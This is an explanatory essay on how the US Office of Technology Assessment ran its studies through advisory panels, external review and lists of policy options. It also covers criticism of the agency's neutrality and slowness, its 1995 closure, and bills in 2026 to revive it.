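# How the US Office of Technology Assessment made its studies: advisory panels, external review and policy options

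## How the Office of Technology Assessment made a study

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small agency of the US Congress that studied the likely effects of technologies, good and bad, and what policy could do about them. Congress created it in October 1972 because members disliked depending on the executive branch for technical advice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* traces this complaint to 1963, when Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees often took expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend its money. Blair, an OTA assistant director, recalled in *Technology Assessment* (1994) that by the early 1970s members also felt outmatched in disputes over a supersonic airliner, an antiballistic missile system and the Trans-Alaska pipeline. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly by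 party, governed OTA as its Technology Assessment Board. In 1995, amid a wider drive to shrink the government, Congress stopped funding OTA, and it closed that September after producing about 750 reports and papers.

The Board set OTA's policies, decided which studies went ahead and appointed the Director for a term of up to six years. Its chair alternated between the Senate and the House with each new Congress, and the Director was a non-voting member. An advisory council of ten outside members and the heads of two other congressional agencies met every six months to look at OTA's general direction, and occasionally reviewed one of its research programs in detail. The council was a standing body, but OTA assembled a new advisory panel for each study.

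### From request to release

OTA's main product was the full assessment, a book-length report with major policy content. Most assessments went through the same steps, though staff knew these mainly from experience. An internal task force surveyed the agency in 1980, and OTA's *Report on Task Force Findings and Recommendations* (1980) urged management to describe the process in a workbook of no more than fifty pages. In 1994 Blair told an international audience that nobody could reduce technology assessment to a formula. The sequence below is therefore the usual one, and individual studies varied from it a good deal.

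An Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) study began with conversations between OTA and committee members and their aides, according to the flow chart in *The OTA Legacy*, the archive that the agency put on CD-ROM as it closed. A formal request followed, which under the 1972 Act could come from the chair of any congressional committee, from the Board, or from the Director after consulting the Board. A chair could act alone, on behalf of the committee's senior minority member, or on behalf of a majority of its members. According to OTA's *The Assessment Process*, most requests in practice came from the chair and the senior minority member together, and many had the support of more than one committee.

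OTA often had more requests than it could take on. Staff screened each one by asking whether the agency had the resources, whether it could usefully supply what the committee wanted, and whether interest was broad and bipartisan. Before settling priorities, the directors also consulted other committees with a stake in the subject and spoke informally with Board members. Once the scope was clear, the Director submitted a proposal to the Board, which decided whether to start the study and how much to spend.

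Once a study was approved, staff chose an advisory panel and began the research. The best evidence on how they worked comes from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal study by five OTA staff. They rated 18 of the agency's reports and interviewed the project directors, who had led the studies. The sample was not random, because OTA's program managers had picked the reports as examples of good policy analysis. To describe the problem and its background, half of the projects used literature reviews and half used workshops, where additional experts and stakeholders discussed one part of the subject. About 40 percent used case studies and 30 percent used reports from contractors hired to analyze data or write up particular cases. About a fifth used legal analysis, and about a fifth used quantitative analysis.

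Staff then drafted the report, colleagues and outsiders reviewed it, and staff revised it. The Director approved the revised report and sent it to the Board. OTA could release it only after the Board authorized it.

By voting to release a study, the Board certified that OTA had followed its process faithfully, by considering the relevant interests and putting the drafts through extensive outside review. It did not endorse the conclusions. Blair told of a Board member who voted to release a controversial study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release criticizing some of its policy options. Some people called this hypocritical, but Blair thought the member had done both of his jobs properly, since he had judged the process as a governor of OTA and the options as a representative of his constituents.

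Once the Board had agreed, OTA sent the report to the committees that had asked for it and a summary to every member of Congress, and then released it to the public. Press conferences, briefings and testimony at hearings could follow. The 1980 task force complained that too many studies stopped at publication, and asked management to set aside staff time for explaining the findings.

### Staff, money and outside help

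By its last years, OTA had about 200 staff, two-thirds of them researchers. About 40 percent of the researchers held temporary appointments, because the agency recruited people specifically for studies under way. It used temporary appointments partly because Congress capped its core staff at 143 from fiscal year 1985. The agency's annual appropriation grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995.

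The average team in the 18 studies covered by the 1993 staff assessment had four people, including the project director. A natural scientist or engineer led half of the projects. Two-thirds of the teams included a social or policy scientist and a third included a lawyer, but only a sixth included an economist. Eleven of the studies cost between $300,000 and $600,000, four cost less and three cost more. This fits Blair's figure of about $500,000 in direct costs for a typical study, though indirect costs were often substantial too. A typical study usually took 18 to 24 months.

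Four people could hardly master everything that went into a 250-page report on a subject like nuclear power, and OTA did not expect them to. According to Blair, the agency drew on outside resources for most of its analysis and often acted as a translator of the technical literature. Nearly 5,000 panelists and workshop participants came to OTA each year. The agency released roughly 24 full reports in a typical year, which is about 200 participants per report, although some of them must have come for shorter papers.

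### The advisory panel

Every full assessment had its own advisory panel of technical experts and stakeholders (people or groups with an interest in the policy decision, such as companies, unions, patient groups or state governments). Banta and Behney, who helped run the health studies, recalled in *Office of Technology Assessment health program* (2009) that they looked for panelists with knowledge and experience who were also willing to listen and respond to other points of view. They chose the chair with particular care.

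In OTA's early days, Board members helped appoint staff and involved themselves directly in studies. In the late 1970s the Board accepted that objective analysis required some distance, and it removed the choice of project staff and panelists from the members' offices. From then on, OTA's own staff assembled the panels. Blair considered this change crucial to the agency's reputation for objectivity and urged other governments planning a similar office to consider it carefully.

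A panel met two or three times during a study. Early on, panelists helped to refine the scope, suggested other approaches and pointed out sources and perspectives that staff had missed. They read documents during the work and criticized the report in its final stages. The 1993 staff assessment advised project directors to use the early meetings to identify the main policy issues, and to spend part of the later ones framing and analyzing findings and options. Its five authors also used a panel for their own small study. The 14 panelists, most of them senior OTA colleagues, met once to discuss the study plan and once to discuss a first draft.

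Panels seem to have contributed less to the policy options than this schedule suggests. When the 1993 team asked project directors how the options were developed, about half named brainstorming among the staff, about half named the project director "sitting and thinking", and few mentioned the panel. But the question was open-ended, and the team conceded that a checklist of methods might have produced different counts.

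OTA did not require its panels to reach a consensus. Blair explained that if a consensus had been within reach, Congress probably would not have asked for the study. Staff wanted a wide range of views, and requiring agreement would have given them a reason to avoid difficult panelists. Because a panel that did not have to agree could not easily answer for the text, OTA kept full responsibility for the content and conclusions of each report. A manufacturer and a union official could sit on the same panel without either having to defend the final wording or being able to veto it.

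### How the health program learned to use panels

New staff had to learn this process, as the early reports of OTA's health program show. OTA started the program in 1975, and much of its early work stemmed from a letter that Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits sent that year. They asked whether costly new medical technologies should need a reasonable justification before they came into general use. David Banta, whom OTA had hired to start the work, was eager to tackle efficacy, the question of whether treatments do what they are supposed to do. But he realized that he did not know enough about technology assessment in general, how medical technologies develop, or how to work with an advisory panel to produce an effective report.

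The program began with a broader study of how to assess the social effects of medical technology, which Banta and Behney later called a kind of "shake-down" cruise. The study had little visible impact. Banta and a colleague were proud of their chapter on medical research and development, but the program's manager at the time thought it fitted badly and moved it to an appendix. Banta and Behney thought this appendix probably turned out to be the most influential part of the report.

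The staff remembered the panel for the second report, on efficacy and safety, as excellent and enormously helpful. But staff and panelists were so absorbed in the medical evidence that they almost forgot an important goal of the study, which was to work out how policymakers could use information on efficacy and safety. Nobody involved had experience in policy analysis, so the panel did not catch the omission earlier than the staff did. It came up only at the last panel meeting. A study had only two or three meetings, so a gap found at the last one was very hard to fill. They could do little except publish the report as it stood and add a short discussion to open the subject.

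The third study, on cost-effectiveness, began in 1978 under Clyde Behney. Its staff examined federal health programs to see where cost-effectiveness analysis could help with decisions, and they set out several policy options. Behney had a generous budget, with seven other professionals, several contractors and a series of commissioned case studies. Kenneth Warner, a University of Michigan professor whom Banta and Behney had singled out for his contributions to the previous panel, carried out the literature review, so panels evidently also helped the staff find contributors for later studies.

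### External review

The advisory panel was the core of external review, but many other people also reviewed each report. Reports went through several rounds of review, and Blair put the number of reviewers at "often as many as a hundred", with many different perspectives. Most reviewers were probably unpaid. The 1993 staff assessment discussed ways to speed up studies and suggested that a tighter schedule might require paying reviewers.

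Reviewers could help most while a study could still change, but OTA had trouble involving them that early. The 1980 task force found that project schedules often left too little time for review and revision, that review began too late in a study, and that internal review easily became bogged down as a result. It wanted every report to go through intensive internal and external review before the Board saw it. It also proposed checkpoints at five stages: the proposal, the project plan, the research results and outline, the first working draft, and the final draft. The task force warned that making more than minor edits to the final draft could be slow and demoralizing for everyone.

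Thirteen years later, in 1993, review still came near the end of a study. A team that year found that project directors depended "religiously" on the review of contractors' reports and draft chapters, both inside and outside OTA. Some first-time project directors, who had little other guidance, told the team that they were trusting the process and hoping that review would keep them from getting too far off track. A hundred reviewers can catch errors and unfair treatment in a finished draft, but they can do little at that stage if the study asked the wrong question.

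Staff had to revise the draft in light of the comments before it went to the Director, and the Board then had to be satisfied that extensive outside review had taken place. Neither Blair nor the 1980 task force mentions a rule that staff answer each comment in writing. Since OTA kept responsibility for the text, staff could presumably reject a comment.

OTA's peer review differed from a scientific journal's. A journal editor typically sends a manuscript to two or three specialists, often anonymous to the author, and uses their advice to accept or reject it. OTA organized the review of its own reports. It used far more reviewers, including interested parties as well as specialists, and asked them to improve a study that Congress had already requested. This was a good way to expose a draft to people who knew the facts or stood to lose from the policy, but it was less independent because no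 outside editor mediated between the authors and their critics.

The consensus reports of the National Academies, private nonprofit bodies that advise the US government on science, also differ from OTA's in who controls the text. Banta and Behney compared OTA with the Institute of Medicine, the Academies' health arm, where Behney later worked. There, a committee of outside experts controlled the study and the staff answered to it, while the Institute kept overall control of quality. At OTA, the staff controlled the study and the outside experts only advised. Banta and Behney, who were judging their own former agency, thought this made OTA's reports better, because the people in charge understood Congress and had general expertise. They also admitted that most of the time it was "a distinction without a difference".

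## The case for the method: balanced advice and options instead of recommendations

OTA's defenders start from the awkward position of advising Congress. A president's science adviser works for one person and can openly share that person's aims, but OTA worked for two chambers and two parties, and the committee chairs who requested its studies could lose their posts at any election. If one party came to see OTA as the other's advocate, its members would stop trusting the reports and might cut off OTA's funding once in the majority. The political scientist Bimber, who called OTA's approach a "strategy of neutrality", linked experts' political strategies to the structure of the institutions they serve in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, and used OTA's history to test the idea.

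Defenders also argue that Congress should make the decisions. A technical study can estimate a policy's effects and cost, but whether the effects are worth the cost depends on values, and voters elect members of Congress to make that kind of judgment. In a later interview, Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, Peter Blair said that OTA put a high priority on staying out of the "values-based part of the debate". He thought recommendations would have required information from outside the assessment. So OTA put people who disagreed on the same panel, did not ask them to reach a consensus, and laid out several courses of action with their likely consequences.

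Critics have often argued that members of Congress can simply ask scientists. Representative Dana Rohrabacher of California raised this objection with Blair at a hearing in 2005, during a housing crisis in that state. Blair answered, "What you really need, Congressman, is a house inspector." He meant someone independent who could judge the quality of all the available information and fit it to what Congress needed. A house inspector reports on the condition of a house and leaves the buyer to decide whether to buy it.

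### How options became the rule

OTA's first assessment, *Drug Bioequivalence* (July 1974), made recommendations. It dealt with whether different versions of the same drug have the same effect in the body. Blair told Statecraft that the agency soon saw making recommendations as probably a mistake. His book *Startup* (2013) dates the change to the earliest assessments, when staff got used to describing the strengths and weaknesses of alternative policies, often in great detail, and seldom recommended any of them. In the interview he said that OTA made no recommendations after the first assessment, but "seldom", which he also used in a 1994 talk, fits the evidence better.

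Offering options did not keep OTA out of party politics. By 1977 its founding director, Emilio Daddario, had resigned, and a columnist in the *New York Times* had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking control of OTA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) adds that appropriators had cut the budget, the Board's Republican vice chair had quit, and Board members had their own aides working inside OTA. Warner's *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (1984) reports that Representative Marjorie Holt left the Board complaining of Kennedy's dominance, apparently the same departure. Some critics on the left complained instead that OTA was a rubber stamp for the White House. OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977* gave a calmer account, saying that Daddario had always planned to leave after the agency's first phase.

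Most of these complaints were about who controlled OTA rather than what its reports advised. The Board therefore put some distance between the politicians and the work by giving up its say over project staff and panelists. John Gibbons, the Director from 1979, also tried to keep OTA out of quarrels between the parties. Policy options were only one part of OTA's neutrality and had not been enough on their own.

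The agency's reputation recovered. Reppert (1988), in the Associated Press story *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*, recalled that some conservatives had seen OTA as a "shadow brain trust" for Kennedy, and judged that it had largely overcome such suspicions. In 1991, a joint project of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, concluded that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. The project attributed this largely to "its efforts to avoid taking firm stands on policy issues", according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019). Even in 1995, a plan to save the agency won support from both parties in the House, Sternberg reported at the time in *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress, Draws From Both Sides*.

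The plan failed. Neutrality could keep both parties from rejecting OTA's advice, but it gave new members of Congress no particular reason to want it. Blair explains that OTA's supporters were mostly committee leaders, and that the 1994 election brought in a large group of new members who did not know what the agency was. Cato Unbound similarly cites Bimber's observation that OTA's contribution to policymaking was less formalized than that of its sister agencies, and calls OTA "an easy choice" for the budget cutters.

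### The missile defense paper of 1984

The hardest test of OTA's reputation came in 1984, over President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles. OTA had hired Ashton Carter, a former employee and future Secretary of Defense, to study whether lasers and similar weapons in space could stop an attack. During the study, Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, asked OTA to publish his findings before a hearing that April. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) judged a successful defense of this kind so unlikely that neither the public nor national policy should count on it.

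On June 4 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, William Taft, asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper, and the Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's critiques to three outsiders: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent, and William Perry, a former under secretary of defense. They praised the paper and advised him to keep it, and he did. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle 1995) argued that Congress had created OTA above all to get technical advice independent of the executive branch. By that standard, withdrawing the paper would have been a serious failure.

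Warner, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, saw the affair very differently. He pointed out that Carter had ties to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the program, and argued that Gibbons's three reviewers were also unsympathetic to it. He thought the paper had probably revealed classified information, too. OTA was by then preparing a full assessment of missile defense, and by Warner's count opponents on its advisory panel outnumbered sympathizers by about four to one. Blair, who was at OTA at the time, rejects the charge of partisanship. He told Statecraft that Carter asked only whether the system would work, and that the evidence then showed fairly clearly that the original design would not.

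Blair's answer is a good one on the physics, because a technical finding can hurt one party without being partisan. But Carter also wrote about what should not guide national policy, which goes beyond whether the weapons would work and comes close to a recommendation.

The affair is also limited evidence about OTA's usual method, because Carter's work came out as a background paper, which did not need the Board's approval. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the Director could spend without asking the Board. Warner himself thought that OTA's quality controls were on the whole as careful as those of its sister agencies. He wanted the Board to approve every publication, which would have ended the exemption for background papers. He also wanted Board members to nominate some of the panelists and reviewers, which would have partly reversed the separation that OTA had made in the late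 1970s to protect its objectivity.

### Options done well: *Critical Connections*

*Critical Connections*, a study of how new communications technologies were changing American life, shows how much work a good set of options takes. It ran to about 400 pages, took around three years and cost about $500,000. The staff sorted the policy problems into five areas:

- fair access to communications
- the security and survival of the network
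- making different systems work together
- modernizing the network
- deciding which authorities should make communications policy

Each area had its own chapter and roughly ten options, for a total of more than 50.

In each area the staff tried to include some options that involved little federal action and some that involved a good deal. To modernize the network, for instance, Congress could involve the government directly, offer companies tax credits or other indirect incentives, or change the regulations to make modernization more attractive. The staff also discussed historical and legal precedents for many of the options and how industry, regulators, universities and individual users would see them.

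The staff dealt with values by making them explicit. A member of Congress could see communication as a commodity, as a means to economic growth, or as basic infrastructure for society. The staff showed which options fitted each vision, so that members with different politics could each find a consistent set of policies. They also warned repeatedly that Congress could not maximize everything at once, because more security, for example, might mean less access. The five OTA staff who reviewed the study for the agency in 1993 admired this approach and found "no sense that they [the options] are recommendations".

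Even so, the study was not entirely neutral. Its staff warned that if Congress failed to act decisively, rapid technical change and increasingly entrenched interests would take the choice away from it. A member who wanted Congress to leave the industry alone could reasonably have seen that warning as taking a side.

### What the 1993 staff assessment found

Few OTA reports handled options this well, judging by the rest of the 1993 review. The managers of OTA's nine programs nominated 27 reports, and the review team kept 18, two from each program. Two team members read each report, discussed it, and rated it from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). For an outside view, the team paid four former congressional staff to evaluate 12 reports by their own criteria, and interviewed 13 current staff by telephone. It also held a workshop with ten outside experts and commissioned essays from five former project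 directors.

Because managers had picked the reports as good ones, weak analysis was probably at least as common in the rest of OTA's work. The effect on the number of recommendations is harder to guess. Managers may have liked reports with firm conclusions, which would make recommendations more common in the sample than usual. The team knew the sample's limits and joked that it consisted of 18 statistical "outliers". The raters were also judging their own colleagues.

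The 18 reports averaged 3.8 for their analysis of the policy problem but only 2.8 for their options. The 13 that started from a problem Congress wanted to fix averaged 4.1 for the problem and 3 for the options. The other five, which started from a technology and covered its possible effects, averaged 3.1 and 2.3. The team thought current problems might be easier to analyze than future ones, and warned that the sample was small. But the five technology reports were the closest to OTA's original purpose of giving early warning about new technologies.

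Eight of the 18 reports had little or no analysis of their options, such as estimates of cost, effectiveness or unintended consequences. Only nine compared one option or strategy with another. This seriously weakens the defenders' argument, because an adviser who makes no recommendations is useful mainly for showing what each choice would lead to, and a bare list does not do that. Congressional staff were almost unanimous that OTA should analyze any options it presented, and some told the team not to bother listing options without analyzing them.

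The weakness had much to do with how project teams spent their time. Nearly all the project directors said they had put more effort into the problem than into the options, which took up about 15 percent of the average report. To develop the options, they mostly relied on brainstorming or their own thinking, and several described rushing to do the policy work in the last few weeks. Outside review came too late to make up for this.

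Congress's preferences may have contributed. Of the 13 current staff, four found the analysis of the problem more useful, four preferred the analysis of options, and five wanted both, though three of those five leaned toward options. A project director could therefore concentrate on the problem and still satisfy some of those who had requested the study. *Ownership of Human Tissues and Cells*, for example, devoted only five of its 168 pages to policy issues and options. The team still thought it a success because the subject was new and Congress mainly needed to understand it.

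The team heard no complaints that OTA consistently favored one party, but it did find lapses in objectivity, most of them minor. The arguments in one report were so one-sided that a reader could have accused OTA of outright advocacy. A few other reports took a controversial premise for granted. The team's report gives the number of OTA reports with lapses as seven in chapter 1, but as one-third of the 18 in chapter 4, which would be six.

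The exact count may not matter much, because readers disagreed about which reports had lapses. The team and the former congressional staff had ten reports in common, and each group found lapses in five of them. They agreed that two reports had lapses and two did not, and disagreed about the other six. If each group had picked five reports at random, they would have agreed on about five of the ten on average, so their agreement on four was no better than chance. This was awkward for an agency whose access depended on looking fair, because it could not rely on a careful internal check to predict which reports would strike an outsider as biased.

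### Whether evidence can oblige an adviser to recommend

The team was surprised to find that seven of the 18 reports contained recommendations, open or implied. It judged the recommendations well supported in three of them. In the other four, the staff seemed to be expressing a preference without giving reasons, or had left out reasonable alternatives. A former congressional aide complained that the options in one report were "recommendations hidden under another name".

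Many OTA staff believed that they were not allowed to recommend anything. But the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 does not address the subject, and the team found no policy on it from the Board or the Director. Among OTA's sister agencies, the Congressional Research Service almost completely prohibited recommendations, while the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs, made them routinely.

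Former project directors were just as divided. One held that Congress had little need for advice from yet another advocacy organization, and that no OTA report could be too even-handed. Another thought the agency cared too much about balance and too little about being "effective as an agent of change". Several congressional staff agreed with the first view, and one pointed out that OTA, unlike Congress, was not accountable to voters. But many thought that in a few cases the evidence would overwhelmingly favor one way of reaching a specified goal, and that OTA then had a duty to tell Congress so.

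The 1993 staff assessment cites *Transportation of Hazardous Materials* as one such case. OTA's staff concluded that training local emergency workers to deal with chemical accidents was an urgent priority. They estimated that $5 million to $7 million a year in federal money, together with $10 million to $15 million from other sources and existing spending, could provide adequate help. They also proposed a national license for truck drivers, with special certification for hazardous cargo, and offered no alternative. The 1993 team found these conclusions hard to dispute, and a few years later Congress put the license requirement into law.

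The condition of a "specified goal" is important here. Hardly anyone wants untrained firefighters at a chemical spill, so the main question was how to train them, and evidence could do much to answer it. In the dispute over how far to support nuclear power, people disagreed about the goal itself, which data on reactors could not settle. A sensible rule would be to recommend a means when the evidence strongly favors it, and to state the goal openly so that members can reject it. This is consistent with the defenders' own argument because it leaves the value judgment to Congress. It also avoids the false balance of listing a strong option beside two weak ones without comment, which would mislead the reader about the evidence.

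The team left the question to OTA's management and asked it to clarify the policy. It also suggested a standing panel of senior staff whom the Director could consult when someone challenged a report's objectivity.

### The charge that options favored federal action

One participant in the team's workshop criticized OTA for typically offering more federal intervention instead of market solutions or a larger role for state and local governments. The team did not investigate whether this was fair across the agency, but its counts partly support the criticism. Nearly half of the 18 reports included an option to create a new government institution, and only three included options for a smaller federal role. The tone of some reports also favored federal action. The summary of *Making Things Better*, a study of American manufacturing that the team admired, described the government in its opening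 lines as "dozing at the switch".

The team replied that OTA worked for Congress and mostly studied problems that committees had asked it to help solve, so many options would naturally involve federal action, and in some cases nothing else might work. This is a reasonable defense of addressing options to the federal government, but it does not explain why so few would have reduced the federal role. Congress can also repeal a law, end a program or hand a responsibility to the states. *Critical Connections* had included minimal federal action among its choices, and the team acknowledged that leaving out non-federal solutions could make OTA look ideologically biased.

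It therefore advised project directors to at least outline state, local and market alternatives, even without fully analyzing them. That might have made the reports look more balanced, but congressional staff had just told the team that they had no use for options without analysis.

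## The criticism that the studies were too slow and too hard to use

Congressional staff complained that OTA's studies took too long. A Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not passed by the end die. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 staff assessment, the average report took 24 months, and the typical range was 18 to 24. If a committee chair asked for a study in the first month of a new Congress and OTA began at once, the report would usually come out between July of the second year, when many members were campaigning for re-election, and the end of the term. By then the committee might have written its bill without the study, and it might soon have a new chair. Some studies, such as *Critical Connections*, took well over two years.

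The four former congressional staff who evaluated reports for the 1993 team also listed what they wanted from policy analysis. They agreed most strongly that a report should be easy to read, objective and on time. Current and former staff generally thought OTA did well on objectivity and less well on readability and timeliness. An aide drafting a bill turns to something else when a report is late or hard to read.

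### Where the time went

The 1993 staff assessment attributed late reports to both OTA and Congress. OTA sometimes agreed to a schedule it could not keep, because the staff it needed were unavailable or it had underestimated the work. Committees sometimes did not foresee what they would need and made their requests too late for OTA to complete a full assessment. Even a study finished on schedule could be too slow, since some decisions could not wait two years. Several congressional staff were frustrated that OTA could not do something more modest in such cases that still included policy options.

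Panels and outside review took up some of the time, and the 1993 team suggested that short assessments might need smaller panels and paid reviewers. But OTA could not simply drop these steps, because they were what the Board vouched for when it voted to release a report.

Two of the 18 reports in the 1993 sample took far less work than usual. *Exploring the Moon and Mars* took about six person-months, and *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy* took about 15. A typical team of four would put in 36 person-months over 18 months even if everyone worked only half time.

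Both studies had narrow aims. *Exploring the Moon and Mars* concentrated on framing the main policy issues, and *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy* examined one controversial option in detail. Both also had project directors who had led several assessments and already knew something about the subject. OTA could not count on such directors, since many of its researchers were temporary and many first-time project directors felt lost at the start of a study.

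The fuel economy study saved OTA staff effort, but it did not reach Congress much sooner than a typical study. Because one person did all the work, it took about 15 months, only three months less than the low end of the typical range. Its project director estimated that a second person could have brought it in under a year. That is probably a fairer guide to what OTA could have achieved with small studies, and it would have left a committee a good part of a two-year term to use the results. But the 1993 team had no time to evaluate several other short assessments OTA had tried, and the two it examined were in the sample because managers considered them good, so they show that quick, good studies were possible but not how often quick studies went wrong.

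### Long reports and busy readers

Most of the current congressional staff whom the 1993 team interviewed usually had time to read only the summary of an OTA report. Others used the summary to find the one chapter they needed. Committee staff who were writing legislation wanted to follow a point from the summary to the evidence behind it. Many stressed the importance of an index, but eight of the 18 reports didn't have one.

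The team rated ten of the reports very good or excellent for ease of reading, five okay, and three fair or poor. In some, the team could hardly locate the findings and options. Some reports took hours or days to absorb. The former congressional staff were harsher. They found that a third of the 12 reports they read had major organization and format problems that made them extremely difficult to use.

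The criticism that the studies were hard to use was much easier to answer than the complaint about speed. An index, a clear summary and chapters that follow the summary's order add little time to a two-year study and don't weaken its advisory panel or review. The 1993 staff assessment recommended all of these and suggested that OTA try having a managing editor for six months to a year. The editor would read every draft assessment and advise the project team, which would keep the final say. This would take a week or two of the editor's time per project.

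The team expected some resistance because colleagues might see an editor as another layer of review that would cause delay. The colleagues' experience with freelance editors had also been mixed. In a 1987 survey, staff on about half of the projects that had hired an editor were unhappy with the result, and staff on about half of the others regretted not hiring one.

### The case for taking longer

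OTA's staff knew of several laws that passed about five years after an OTA report and showed clear signs of that work. A report that came too late for one Congress could therefore still help a later one. This is plausible because Congress often returns to a subject several times before it passes a law, and in such cases it would have made little difference whether the study took 15 months or 24. The laws are weaker evidence of OTA's influence, since other advisers may have proposed the same measures in the meantime. A later law was also little help to the chair who had asked for the study and wanted to act on it.

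A more ambitious defense is that OTA existed to look further ahead than Congress normally does. An outside expert at the 1993 team's workshop urged OTA's leaders to resist requests for short-term analysis. The expert argued that every quick study took staff and consultants away from the one place in the federal government that could "sit and think about longer term issues", especially those where a hasty decision could do irreversible harm. Another participant strongly agreed.

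This answer works for only five of the 18 sampled reports, the ones that started from a technology instead of an existing problem, and the team had rated those five lower. The other 13 addressed problems that committees already faced, so the committees had good reason to care when the reports arrived.

OTA could also give committees interim products while they waited, such as briefings, workshops or analyses of bills. The 1993 team favored experimenting with these but warned that they inevitably delayed the final report. One project had spent as much time analyzing bills as on its full assessment. Interim products were also hard to combine with panels and review. Panels met too rarely to check an answer that a committee needed the following week, so OTA would have had to give such answers on the authority of its staff alone.

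### Whether slowness closed the office

Erica Goldman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, argues that OTA closed because "too few members ever used it". She draws on work by the science policy scholars David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice shapes decisions only if it is credible (technically sound), legitimate (fair to the parties) and salient (relevant to what the decision-maker needs at the time). They also found that trying to improve one of these usually weakens the others. In Goldman's view, OTA took most of a decade to become credible and legitimate, and never became salient.

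The panels and reviews that made OTA's reports credible and legitimate also made them late. Committees asked for more studies than OTA could take on, but an ordinary member could not order one. Demand could therefore be strong among the few members who ran committees and weak among the rest.

Others blamed the closure on politics. A week after Congress cut OTA from its budget, Granger Morgan, an engineer who had once worked there, wrote that the agency was small and "got lost in the dust of the political stampede" to downsize. The advocacy group CSRL (2026), which quotes that article, also reports his later view that highly visible work on subjects like missile defense had got OTA into trouble. Robert Filner, a former Democratic congressman, said in CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* that House Speaker Newt Gingrich "had to cut something" and that OTA had little political support.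 Harvard's Ash Center (2024) called the closure part of a "largely symbolic" effort to save money.

None of these witnesses is neutral. A former staff member and a Democrat might prefer to blame a Republican budget drive, while Goldman wants Congress to design a new office around demand. But their accounts are compatible. Congress was looking for something to cut in 1995 because of the budget drive, and OTA was an easy choice because it lacked wider support. The agency was also not at its strongest. Reppert's *Internal Problems Confront OTA In Wake Of John Gibbons's Move* described a difficult period of reorganization and tighter budgets a year after Gibbons left to become the President's science adviser.

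According to Blair, OTA's main supporters were the committee leaders, who were the ones waiting for its studies. This suggests that slow reports were not the main reason for the closure, though slowness could still have hurt OTA indirectly. The members first elected in 1994 arrived in January 1995, and House and Senate negotiators agreed to close OTA on July 27, as Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. Even if OTA had begun a study for the new members on their first day, they would probably have had to wait another year for the report. Answering their questions within a few weeks might have won some of them over, but it is doubtful that this would have been enough against a Speaker determined to cut the budget.

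### What reformers would change

Members of Congress have tried to revive OTA every few years. A 2019 attempt failed largely because of the findings of a review that Congress had chartered, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020). On October 29, 2026, Representative Mark Takano, three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, which would bring OTA back as the Congressional Office of Technology.

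The sponsors' main response to the complaint about speed is a two-week deadline for the new office to answer questions, which Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. The office would still carry out longer assessments, according to *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, the Federation of American Scientists' endorsement of the bill. The federation's chief executive, Daniel Correa, said that artificial intelligence was changing the assumptions behind policy "faster than policymakers can build their own expertise". A study of AI that took OTA's usual two years would probably describe systems that their developers had already replaced.

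Takano's earlier bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), gives more detail on how such an office could work, although the 2026 bill may differ from it. Any member of Congress could have requested a study. The Board would have reviewed the requests, and the office would have tried to accept equal numbers from each party and to explain its decisions to the members who made them. Once a year, members could have proposed subjects at a Board meeting. These rules address the weakness Goldman describes, because they would give every member a reason to know the office exists.

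The 2023 bill would also have allowed quick work. Staff could have briefed members and helped them with legislation without going to the Board, as long as they relied on existing research and their own expertise. They could also have presented preliminary findings and offered policy options when a member requested them. The bill left the use of advisory panels and outside review to the office, so its full assessments could have taken as long as OTA's did.

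An office that answers many questions in two weeks will sooner or later anger one party with an answer that had no panel, review or Board vote behind it. OTA knew this risk from Carter's paper on missile defense, which had not needed the Board's approval either. The requirement to rely on existing research is a sensible protection, but a new office would have little research of its own, and OTA's reports are now more than thirty years old. The office would probably need to complete some long studies before it could give many good short answers.

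The staffing and funding plans also seem better suited to short answers than to long studies. Will reports that the 2026 bill would let the office employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. Few of them could stay for all of a typical 18-month study. The bill doesn't specify a budget, and the most recent request was for $6 million. Even before adjusting for inflation, that is less than a third of what OTA received in its last full year.

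On November 2, the bill had about two months left before the Congress ended, and similar bills had failed to advance in earlier Congresses. If it does not pass in time, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Some critics doubt that Congress needs a new office, arguing that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, can do the work. CSRL acknowledges this argument but disagrees with it. The Federation of American Scientists replies that CRS has to provide rapid information on every subject before Congress, while GAO mainly evaluates existing programs. This understates GAO's role, since it has its own Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics office.

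The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to study biotechnology and national security, would rather build on that office. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a bill the commission has drafted to write the office into law and fund it. This would spare Congress from having to start a new agency. But GAO's auditors routinely made recommendations, at least in OTA's day, so if Congress wanted options in OTA's style, GAO would have to keep its assessments clearly separate from its audits.

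## The criticism that experts dominated and the public was left out

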